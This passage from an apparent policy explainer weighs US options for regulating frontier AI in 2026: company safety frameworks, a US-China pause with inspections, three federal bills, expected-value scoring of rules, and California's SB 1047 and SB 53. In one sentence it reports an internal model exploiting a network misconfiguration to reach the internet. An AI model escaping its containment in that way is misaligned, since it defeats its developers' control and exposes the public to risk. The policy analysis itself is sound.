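Companies' safety policies show that they worry about the same dilemma. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) presents its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back whenever its safeguards fell short. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

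These policies are good evidence that a company would be reluctant to bear a heavy restriction alone, but not that it would break one that also bound its competitors. If anything, a company that makes its restraint conditional on its rivals' restraint is signaling that it would find a common rule easier to accept. However, each company decides for itself whether its rivals have fallen short, and it may have a commercial reason to conclude that they have.

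In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps to deal with this. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately but made the other two depend on other people. The evaluators are the company-level counterpart of Gan's inspectors, since nobody can rely on a rival's promise to slow down without a way to check it.

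In November Anthropic went a little further. It had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a frontier-advancing model to research more capable ones. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, described the delay as "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

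The delay is therefore some evidence that a company will sometimes voluntarily let competitors gain on it. However, Anthropic used the time mainly to protect its model from theft and improve its alignment training, which also benefit the company. It can end the 14-day wait whenever it likes. Neither step shows what it would do under a limit that lasted for years and drove away customers.

Anthropic's overall pace suggests the opposite. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks between August and October examining the company's internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Amodei published his call to slow down midway through that period.

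The figure is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

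This isn't defection, because no agreement existed for Anthropic to break, though someone might call it hypocrisy. Because the comparison is with the previous year, it can't show whether the company sped up or slowed down after the September essay. It does show how strong the incentive is to keep using AI for research. METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the recent acceleration. A company that stops using its newest models for research gives up that help while its rivals keep it.

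Rivals have so far given up little by supporting pacing. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to the September plan, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when it proposed slowing down, and asks why the industry should regulate itself. By December, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for Amodei's legislative proposals. If a rule binds only one company, the others are therefore almost certain to defect by carrying on as before, and a drafter should expect such a rule either to demand little of that company or not to last.

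### When a rule binds every American company

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what they called "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala).

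Because the accord covers several rivals at once, each has less reason to fear that it is the only one paying for audits. But the accord has no penalty for leaving, and the commitments that these reports describe concern how companies check their work, so a company could honour them all and still race to develop AI faster than its rivals. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the framework binding. That would make the audits a real constraint but still wouldn't limit training.

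A statute can largely solve the problem of defection between American companies. In Gan's model, the only punishment for a country that cheats is a return to the race. Under a statute, the government could fine a company, stop its training run or prosecute its executives, so a company that cheats could end up much worse off than if there had been no agreement. Congress can also authorise cooperation that companies can't safely arrange themselves. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support, presumably because agreements between competitors to restrict output can break antitrust law. A company that told Congress it would slow down if its rivals did too should be able to accept a cap on all of them.

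An American slowdown would leave developers in other countries free to continue. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes the common objection that this would give China the lead. Chinese developers would not be breaking an agreement by continuing, but the effect on the American decision about whether to slow down is similar to that of defection.

Gan's simulations partly support this objection but show that it is too broad. If the follower keeps racing, a leader can pause for 12 months before losing its lead. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, spent on safety research, lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent. If both countries pause for 12 months, the risk falls to 27 per cent, so China's refusal would add only two percentage points. A joint pause can last 24 months, however, which lowers the risk to 7 per cent.

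These figures assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other. If both countries' programmes instead run to completion, a pause by the leader alone lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent. Anyone who uses the model to support a pause by the United States alone has to defend this large assumption.

The effect of a domestic rule also depends on its design. In the same simulations, catastrophe risk is 41 per cent when the leader is held to spending 5 per cent of its compute on capability research and 25 per cent on safety. A ceiling on monthly risk raises the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, because it slows the leader mostly near the end, when its systems are most dangerous, and lets an unrestrained follower catch up at that point. Making researchers use models from several months earlier also raises the risk, to 87 per cent. Anthropic's 14-day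 wait works on the same principle, but it is short enough that any such effect would be far smaller.

Gan doesn't simulate a cap on the size of training runs. A fixed cap might behave like the risk ceiling, because it has no effect until companies reach the limit and then holds them there. The aide should at least ask whether a rule that starts earlier and restricts less would be safer while China is free to continue. Better protection against theft would help under either rule. In the model, halving the rate at which techniques spread from the leader lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15.

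### When a rule binds both countries

The time the United States would have to respond to a Chinese breakout depends on the current gap in capability, and estimates of that gap vary. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading downloadable model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put the gap between downloadable and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Both comparisons leave out unreleased models, which METR's work at Anthropic also covered, so the gap between the strongest systems could be different.

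A three-month gap would be much less comfortable than the six-month gap in the main example, but how much less depends on why China is so close. If Chinese developers' only advantage is that they have half as far to go, they would take about eight months to catch up with a paused leader under Gan's simplest formula, which is long enough for an agreement to begin. If they keep pace entirely through their own research, they would take only three months, and no agreement in the example could start, even if monitoring cost half as much. Whether Chinese progress relies on American models, as Lifland and colleagues argue, is therefore one of the most useful facts to establish before negotiating.

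The governments haven't agreed to limit anything, so their conduct so far is little evidence of whether they would cheat. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei links to a White House fact sheet on the reporting channel, so at least that step is in writing.

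The results of the November meeting in Shenzhen are vaguer. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that President Trump said he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such commitment in any written statement released after the talks.

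The reported outcomes of these meetings include no limits on training, no chip counts and no inspections. The talks are weak evidence that both governments see a shared danger, and a hotline could make a later dispute over suspected cheating easier to handle. But a government can support human control in general and still refuse to open a data centre to inspectors. Without an agreed written text, the two governments could also interpret their commitments differently and both claim to comply.

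Older agreements give some indication of how states behave with and without inspections. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which had no inspection system, and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. It later accepted on-site inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and destroyed the missiles that the treaty banned. Those inspections ended in 2001, and in 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that broke the treaty. Many other things changed over those years, so the pattern doesn't prove that inspections made the difference. But it fits the model better than it fits the belief that rivals always cheat or that signing a treaty is enough to make them comply.

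For an agreement with China, the aide should estimate the probability of defection separately for each type of agreement. The estimate should be high for a pause without inspectors and lower for a pause of about a year with inspectors in declared data centres, a count of new chips and American companies ready to restart, though nobody has the evidence to say how much lower. The staged treaty proposals that run for five years or more need terms that keep working as the response window shrinks. The aide would learn more from a small trial, such as each government letting the other's inspectors count the chips at one site, than from further summit statements.

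## Comparing options by effectiveness and accessibility

The aide now has rough evidence of how likely lobbyists, voters and foreign governments are to block a rule. But the rule most likely to pass may do very little, so the aide also has to estimate what each rule would achieve, and weigh both estimates when choosing which to pursue.

### Why useful rules tend to be harder to pass

People who work on AI policy often describe a trade-off between a proposal's usefulness and its feasibility. Rules that greatly reduce risk usually stop developers from doing something they want to do, so developers fight them harder. A company can accept a duty to publish a safety plan that it writes itself, but it has more reason to fight a duty to halt a training run until outsiders are satisfied, because it could lose its lead over rivals.

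Drafters often weaken their proposals somewhat to win votes. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) summarises a law firm's analysis of the Great American AI Act, the federal draft from June 2026. The draft left most companies that merely use AI outside its scope, relied on voluntary security standards, and would have overridden state laws on model development for only three years.

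The trade-off has exceptions. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reviews current proposals and calls security rules for training the least controversial, although Lorica is wary of new regulation in general. Developers already want to prevent theft and keep their own AI agents contained. In September an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet, and the company paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. A law adds only what companies wouldn't have done anyway, but in security that could still be a lot. Much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on the public, so a company may spend less on protecting it than the public would want.

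Better arguments can also make a rule more accessible without weakening it, if its opponents share the sponsor's worry and only doubt that the rule would help. Such arguments will do less to persuade opponents who worry about different dangers.

The FRONTIER Act shows how hard it is to tell whether there is a trade-off between a bill's strength and its political support. The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats behind the July version. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, that version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version doesn't override stronger state laws, and it has no Republican sponsor, though Hashim and colleagues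 report that she is still talking to Obernolte. The revision seems to have strengthened the bill but lost it support. However, Hashim and colleagues consider another bill, the SAFE AI Act, the strongest of all, and it has a Republican sponsor.

An aide who ranks proposals by their chance of passing will tend to pick the ones that ask for little. Companies add to this tendency because they will usually support the least demanding of several circulating drafts. Some easy measures may even do harm, in which case improving their chances makes matters worse. Hashim argues that Anthropic's leaked draft would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written", because it would override so many state laws. A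 useful check is to ask what a covered company would have to do differently once the law took effect.

### The options in December 2026

The three serious bills on frontier AI in early December 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The table follows Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the bills and adds an international compute limit, which no government has formally proposed to another.

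| Option | What it requires | Who must agree | Effect if enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluations by independent organisations, but no binding federal safety standards | Congress and the president | Officials learn more about each model and can block a dangerous one |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model | Congress and the president | A model stays off the market until the regulator consents |
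| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, mandatory standards, and liability for developers | Congress and the president | The government can stop a model before the company uses it internally, and can limit how fast capabilities grow |
| International compute limit | A maximum size for training runs, with chip counts and inspections | At least the United States and China | The largest projects in both countries stay below the limit |

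The three bills face the same obstacles in committee, in the Senate and from the president, so their chances of becoming law differ mainly because of what they would require.

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the July version of FRONTIER. Under that version, developers would have had to publish model cards (documents describing a model and how it was tested), manage risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents. Their duties would have varied with their size. The revised bill would do the most good if officials were willing to use their power to block models. It doesn't meet the minimum that ARI and its co-signatories set out in their letter to Senate leaders, which asked for mandatory standards written by the government.

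Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR bill on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Because MONITOR requires approval before release, a slow regulator would delay a model, whereas under FRONTIER a slow regulator may fail to stop one. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That might make it easier for the president to sign, although his June order ruled out mandatory licensing and he may prefer to keep his discretion. The approval requirement would do less about models that a company uses only internally, which is a serious gap because some of the incidents that worried ARI's coalition involved unreleased models.

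In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that independent monitors inside AI companies were among the most promising suggestions. MONITOR and FRONTIER both rely on independent organisations to verify what developers do. Lorica warns against copying the credit-rating agencies, which gave top grades to unsound mortgage securities before the financial crisis while taking fees from the banks that issued them. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards. The Institute for Security and Technology, discussing an earlier proposal, argued that government assessment could be faster and more independent when there are only about five frontier companies. SAFE relies on government assessment, but Lorica expects agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand the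 systems. The aide should therefore read the clauses on fees and staffing before deciding which bill would work better.

SAFE is the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of development. It would let CAISI, the federal AI testing body, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models improve, or on the inputs they use to develop them. Compute is the most obvious input, so the aide's cap could come from an agency decision without Congress voting on a number. The lobbying would then move to the agency.

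The bill's main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the president signed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028, a few weeks before a new administration took office. Some provisions may also be hard to apply. For example, CAISI could require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research. Lorica, discussing similar proposals, asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count as self-improvement. He also asks how a court would distinguish a fault in a model from a mistake by the company that deployed it.

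The sponsors are still revising SAFE. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes it as a floor that states could build on, and Representative Don Beyer asks experts to comment on the forthcoming text. An aide who wants an explicit compute cap could propose one now, with much less effort than starting a separate bill.

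An international limit would need more parties to agree. If it relied on controlling new chips, Taiwan and the Netherlands would also have to cooperate, because TSMC and ASML are based there. A treaty would need approval from two-thirds of the US Senate, though Congress can approve some international agreements by ordinary legislation. But the limit would address the fear of defection, at least for large projects.

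The aide should measure each option against what would happen without it. AEI counts three states with laws on transparency and incident reports, so a federal law that repeated their requirements would add less than it appears to. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. If the developers comply, a law requiring audits would mainly keep the practice going under a later president who didn't care about it.

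### What expert scores measure

Researchers have tried to score AI policies more systematically. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 measures that developers could take. The researchers drew the list from existing literature and refined it at a workshop where 15 people rated an earlier set of 37. The experts said how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. They could also mark a measure as not yet technically feasible.

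| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective, across the four risks | Experts who thought it technically feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | 98% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% | 99% |
| Outside audits before deployment | 62–87% | 98% |
| Limits on risk or capability that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% | 97% |

The percentages reflect how many experts expected a measure to be effective, not how large they thought its effect would be, so they don't show that reporting incidents reduces risk more than halting development does. Nearly everyone can agree that a measure helps a little, but a drastic one may divide people because they disagree about its side effects.

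The feasibility column has an even narrower meaning. At least 91 per cent of the experts considered each measure technically feasible, but the study assumed that the law required it, companies carried it out well, and competent regulators supervised it. Those assumptions set aside most of the aide's problem. Only 7.9 per cent of the sample came from industry, and the survey predates the incidents and bills of 2026. It now mainly records what experts thought would help if the politics were already settled.

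*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), a European study, did cover politics. It used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that explores disagreements among experts instead of pushing them towards consensus. The researchers invited 203 people in April 2024, and 29 took part: 22 in the first round and 19 in the second, with 12 in both. Participants rated the probability and desirability of possible developments on five-point scales. One development was that the EU would establish new ways for the public to take part in AI governance, such as citizen panels.

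The experts tended to see the most desirable policies, including greater citizen participation, as less probable. This fits the usefulness–feasibility trade-off, but it doesn't measure accessibility as the aide needs it, because an expert who rates citizen panels as unlikely may think that the EU would fail to set them up if it tried, or that it would never try. The study was also small, with only two industry respondents in the first round and one in the second. Its participants largely agreed that whether AI rules last would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on technical details, which is a good reason to consider stability.

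*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool for comparing large numbers of policy texts. It scores how strongly each text emphasises safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. The researchers built the scoring rules from expert interviews and computer analysis of policy documents. They also compared the tool's scores with those of commercial language models, which many analysts already use to score bills even though the output varies with the model and the prompt.

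The tool could help the aide sort through hundreds of state bills in an afternoon. But it is designed to measure what a bill emphasises, not how well it would work, so a bill could score highly on safety and security without making anyone safer. Carvão and colleagues argue that every method of policy analysis contains value judgements, including their own, so they publish their criteria and weights for others to challenge.

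None of these studies gives the chance that a particular sponsor could get a particular bill passed. The aide has to estimate that.

### A worked example

Suppose the sponsor has time to pursue only one of three options. Effects are measured in points, and an option that removed all of the risk the sponsor wants to reduce would score 100. An option's value is its chance of adoption if the sponsor pursues it, multiplied by its effect if adopted. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

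| Option | Chance of adoption if pursued | Effect if adopted | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency law | 0.6 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Approval before release | 0.2 | 20 | 4.0 |
| International compute limit | 0.03 | 60 | 1.8 |

These options are simpler than the actual bills. FRONTIER, for example, would combine a transparency law with audits and a power to block models. The 0.6 chance may also be too high. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

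Approval has the highest expected value even though it is only a third as likely to pass as the transparency law. It stays highest as long as its chance of passing is above 15 per cent, since 0.15 × 20 = 3.0. The compute limit overtakes approval if the limit's chance of passing exceeds 4.0/60, or about 6.7 per cent.

A higher effect score alone couldn't put the limit in first place. At a 3 per cent chance of adoption, it would need more than 133 points to beat approval, and the scale stops at 100. Someone who wants the sponsor to pursue the limit therefore has to argue that its chance of adoption is above 3 per cent or that approval is worth less than 4.0. Stressing the danger of AI won't change the ranking, because the scale already measures every option against the same danger.

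### Adding stability and effort

The first calculation assumes that laws are permanent and that the sponsor gives up nothing to campaign for them. To correct this, the aide can multiply each value by the share of the effect that is likely to last, then subtract what the sponsor gives up by making the attempt. This is mostly time, which the sponsor loses whether or not the bill passes.

| Option | Value before | Share of effect that lasts | Cost of effort | Net value |
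|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency law | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Approval before release | 4.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| International compute limit | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.1 |

The transparency law now comes first. In this example its effect lasts because companies already comply with similar state laws, while approval could weaken if a later Congress cut the regulator's staff. The limit loses half its effect as algorithms improve and the response window shrinks. Approval would come first again if it kept more than 82.5 per cent of its effect, so a clause securing the regulator's funding might help the sponsor more than a few extra votes. The limit would now need about an 11.7 per cent chance of passing to come first.

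The same adjustment can account for delay. A measure that starts 18 months after enactment is in force for only half of the first three years. The aide must avoid counting anything twice, though. If 0.2 was already the chance that an approval law passes and lasts ten years, multiplying by 0.7 would penalise the law again for the same weakness.

### When one event changes every chance

A serious AI incident could make several rules more likely to be adopted at once, so their chances of adoption aren't independent. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of such an incident while the sponsor is campaigning. The numbers in this table average out to the chances and values in the first table.

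| Option | Chance without an incident | Value without an incident | Chance after an incident | Value after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency law | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.78 | 3.9 |
| Approval before release | 0.16 | 3.2 | 0.56 | 11.2 |
| International compute limit | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 12.6 |

The limit is by far the worst option without an incident and the best after one. About 70 per cent of its total value of 1.8 comes from the one case in ten in which an incident occurs. The original ranking doesn't show this because it averages two situations that call for different choices. A sponsor who has both texts ready can wait to see which situation arises instead of choosing by the average.

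Treating the options as independent also gives the wrong chance that two of them pass. For approval and the limit, multiplying 0.2 by 0.03 gives 0.6 per cent, but the figures in the table give 1.3 per cent. If both passed, their effects would overlap. If approval removed 20 per cent of the risk and the limit removed 60 per cent of what was left, together they would remove 68 per cent of the risk, rather than the 80 per cent obtained by adding the two figures.

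Each option's chances also depend on the kind of incident. If an American company lost control of its own agents, an approval law would probably become more likely, and Beijing might become more willing to talk. If Chinese spies stole a model and someone used it in an attack, Congress might rush through security rules, and a treaty might become less likely. An aide with enough time would estimate the chances separately for two or three plausible incidents.

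### What survives the objections to scoring

One objection is that the numbers are invented. Too few AI treaties have been attempted for anyone to tell a 3 per cent chance from a 7 per cent one, and the estimated effects are even less certain because they concern catastrophes that haven't happened. Multiplying the two guesses gives a result that looks more precise than either but is still a guess, and an aide who already prefers one option can easily adjust the inputs until that option scores highest.

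People also disagree about what belongs in the score. Someone as cautious about regulation as Lorica might subtract several points from approval because it delays useful products or gives officials power. Even close readers can disagree about a single clause. The law firm's analysis that PYMNTS summarised described the Great American AI Act's preemption as narrow and temporary, while Bullock called it sweeping and thought it outweighed everything good in the draft. If the aide gave the draft a score of 3, a legislator who saw only that number would miss the disagreement they most need to know about.

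The arithmetic is still useful despite these strong objections to using the totals as a ranking. The aide can use it to find the probability at which the choice would change, and then ask only whether the true probability is likely to be higher or lower. For the simple version of the example, this table gives the chance the compute limit would need to beat both other options.

| Chance of approval | If the limit's effect is 40 | If it is 60 | If it is 80 |
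|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 7.5% |

In the top row, approval is worth only 2.0, so the limit has to beat the transparency law instead. Someone who thinks approval would do more harm than good can use that row too.

Across all nine cases, the chance at which the limit becomes worth choosing lies between about 4 and 15 per cent. Two advisers who put the limit's chance at 1 and 3 per cent don't need to settle their disagreement, because neither would choose it. If one says 3 per cent and the other says 20, they would advise the sponsor differently, and they should look for evidence that could settle the question. A written American and Chinese commitment to limit training would be good evidence for the higher figure, while a refusal by either government to let the other count chips at even one site would favour the lower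 one.

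## Choosing the order of interim and ambitious measures

In the worked example, the sponsor had time for only one option. Over several years a sponsor can often pursue more than one, and passing the first may raise or lower the chances of the next. The aide could recommend passing a transparency law now, rejecting that law and campaigning for the compute cap, or drafting the cap and waiting until Congress is ready for it.

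These choices roughly match three paths that Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, described in 2025.

Advocates can raise interest in AI safety by making a better case for it to officials, or to the public in the hope that voters will press officials to act. This assumes that some of these people would care more if they knew more, which Whittlestone calls a reasonable but limited assumption. A better case won't help much with a company that already understands a cap and would lose money from it.

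Advocates can accept the level of interest in AI risk as fixed and look for measures that reduce the risk and also serve a goal officials already have. Whittlestone's examples include using AI to develop vaccines, improving governments' ability to monitor AI, and preparing for attacks on critical infrastructure. The second benefit has to be genuine, as it is with chip tracking, which helps to enforce export controls whether or not Congress ever adopts a cap.

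In one approach, advocates write rules that could not pass today, so that the text is ready when a new capability or a public failure changes officials' minds.

In spring 2026, officials became willing to regulate frontier AI before a statute was in place, which showed why preparation matters. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, and officials who had dismissed such risks began to take them seriously. On 12 June the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from a related model, Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. Bullock objects that officials had to improvise with powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process.

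Whittlestone recommends following all three paths at once and dividing the work among different organisations. A single congressional office can't do all of that, but it can always do the drafting, which takes some staff time and doesn't rule out any other option. The harder decision is whether to pass a weaker law in the meantime.

### How a first step can help

A modest law can create an agency that a stronger law will need. Bullock argues that serious AI regulation would fall to the federal government, which should start early because it can't build the necessary expertise in days or even months. The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and let it write detailed rules for auditors. Staff who had spent two years judging companies' safety plans would be better prepared to enforce a cap than staff hired the week after a disaster.

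A first step can also produce evidence for later ones. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state's approach as starting with transparency to build the evidence for later regulation. The amount of evidence depends on what companies disclose. Bullock notes that xAI complies with the law by publishing a cursory description of its practices, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more.

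Successful laws give later drafters wording to copy and may attract allies. Leicht argues in *The New AI Policy Frontier* that persuading policymakers will probably take repeated small successes. The argument is about proposals to decentralise AI, which legislators know less well than safety rules, so it applies less strongly to a cap.

Even so, the first step might not lead towards the cap, which is Simmons's worry about reform. Gaus's worry is that we might not be able to tell in advance whether it will.

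### Evidence that weak measures crowd out strong ones

Crowding out means adopting a weak measure makes a stronger one less likely. Legislators may feel they have dealt with the problem, or opponents of the stronger measure may tell them they have.

The most direct experimental evidence comes from climate policy. In six experiments published in 2019, behavioural researchers asked people to imagine they were policymakers considering a carbon tax, usually of $40 a ton. Some participants could only accept or reject the tax. Others could also choose a "nudge", a rule that enrols households in a green electricity plan unless they opt out. The tax would reduce emissions much more than the nudge. In the first experiment, with 201 participants, 70 per cent supported the tax when it was the only option and 55 per cent did when the nudge was also available, even though they could choose both.

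Later experiments varied the description of the tax, the kind of nudge and the order of the questions.

| Experiment | Support for the tax alone or asked about first | Support with the nudge available or asked about first |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat with 800 people, tax described mildly | 72% | 63% |
| Same repeat, costs to households spelled out | 46% | 38% |
| Green electricity nudge, costs spelled out | 45% | 26% |
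| Unrelated nudge about retirement saving | 44% | 44% |
| Nudge decided before the tax | 61% | 43% |
| Graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| Final experiment | 70% | 60% |

Both falls in the repeat and the one in the final experiment could be due to chance if taken alone. Pooling the climate results gives an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, which is fairly small but clearly above zero. The unrelated nudge made no difference, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies. More than half of the policy graduates had held jobs that influenced public policy, which makes it harder to dismiss the effect as a mistake by amateurs.

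In the final experiment, the researchers also tested a remedy by explaining how little the nudge would achieve. Support for the tax was 72 per cent with this explanation and 60 per cent without it, while support for the nudge barely changed.

The direction of this effect plausibly carries over to AI, but its size may not. Participants made hypothetical choices within a few minutes, while Congress would consider a transparency law and a cap years apart. A nudge also lacks most of the ways a first law could help a second, such as creating an agency or collecting incident reports. On the other hand, the experiments involved no lobbying, and companies that oppose a cap would have good reason to present a transparency law as a substitute for it, which could make crowding out worse. The remedy is easy to copy, because the sponsor can state in the bill's findings and in every speech which risks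 the first law doesn't address.

### When crowding out should change the order

In the worked example's illustrative scores, a transparency law removed 5 points of risk, while requiring approval before release removed 20 but had only a 20 per cent chance of passing. If passing the transparency law reduced that chance by the largest proportion seen in the experiments (from 45 to 26, or about 42 per cent), it would fall to about 12 per cent. The approval requirement's expected risk reduction would then fall by 1.7 points, so the transparency law would still be worth passing for the 5 points it removes.

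After a serious incident, approval had a 56 per cent chance of passing in the same example. The same proportional fall in that chance would lower its expected effect by 4.7 points, nearly as much as the transparency law gains. For the international compute limit, with a 21 per cent chance after an incident and an effect of 60, the loss would be 5.3 points. A sponsor should therefore be more willing to accept a weak bill in a quiet year than in the weeks after a disaster, when a strong one might pass.

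Survey support doesn't translate directly into votes in Congress. The calculation also leaves out any overlap between the laws' effects and counts the weak bill at its full 5 points. If the bill mostly repeats state law and adds only 1 point, the 1.7 points lost even in a quiet year would outweigh that gain.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and RAISE

California has the longest record of a weaker law following a stronger bill. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, which would have imposed safety duties on developers before they began training the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, asked for an approach based more firmly on evidence, and convened an expert group. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. Newsom signed it that September.

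*California's SB 53*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, lists the provisions Wiener gave up. The last column adds what happened to each one elsewhere, based mostly on the Forum's later comparison of state laws with the Great American AI Act.

| SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) | Later measures |
|---|---|---|
| Annual outside audits | Dropped | Illinois requires audits; the June 2026 federal draft would have required them every six months |
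| Incident reports within 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours in New York and Illinois; 15 days in the federal draft |
| Fines of up to 10% of a model's compute cost, then 30% | At most $1 million per violation | Up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |
| Ability to shut a model down completely | Dropped | Not among the main duties in the New York or Illinois laws |
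| Safety duties before training starts | Dropped | Not among the main duties in the New York or Illinois laws |

For a model that cost $200 million in compute, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $20 million for a first violation, twenty times the maximum under SB 53.

California's weaker law, SB 53, led New York to weaken its stronger bill, the RAISE Act. The version that reached Governor Kathy Hochul would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York governors can negotiate amendments before signing, and when Newsom signed SB 53, the Future of Privacy Forum asked whether Hochul would bring RAISE closer to it. She did, and the enacted law has transparency provisions that Bullock calls substantially identical to California's. Its maximum fine for repeat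 violations is a tenth of the original, and the ban on release isn't among its main duties.

SB 53 therefore seems to have both supported later AI bills and limited how strict some of them became. It gave other legislatures a tested text. Illinois used the same framework and put audits back, and the federal drafters copied some of California's transparency provisions almost word for word. But SB 53 also gave Governor Hochul, who wanted a milder version of New York's RAISE Act, a respectable model for one. She might have weakened RAISE anyway, since AI companies were lobbying against it, and we can't know what New York would have done if Newsom had vetoed SB 53 too.

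There is better evidence that SB 53 made similar rules easier to pass than that it did the same for stronger kinds of rules. Requirements for audits and faster reporting returned within a year, but duties that apply before training did not. The late-2026 federal bills would let officials block dangerous models, but Mythos and that summer's incidents are a better explanation for those powers than a California disclosure law.

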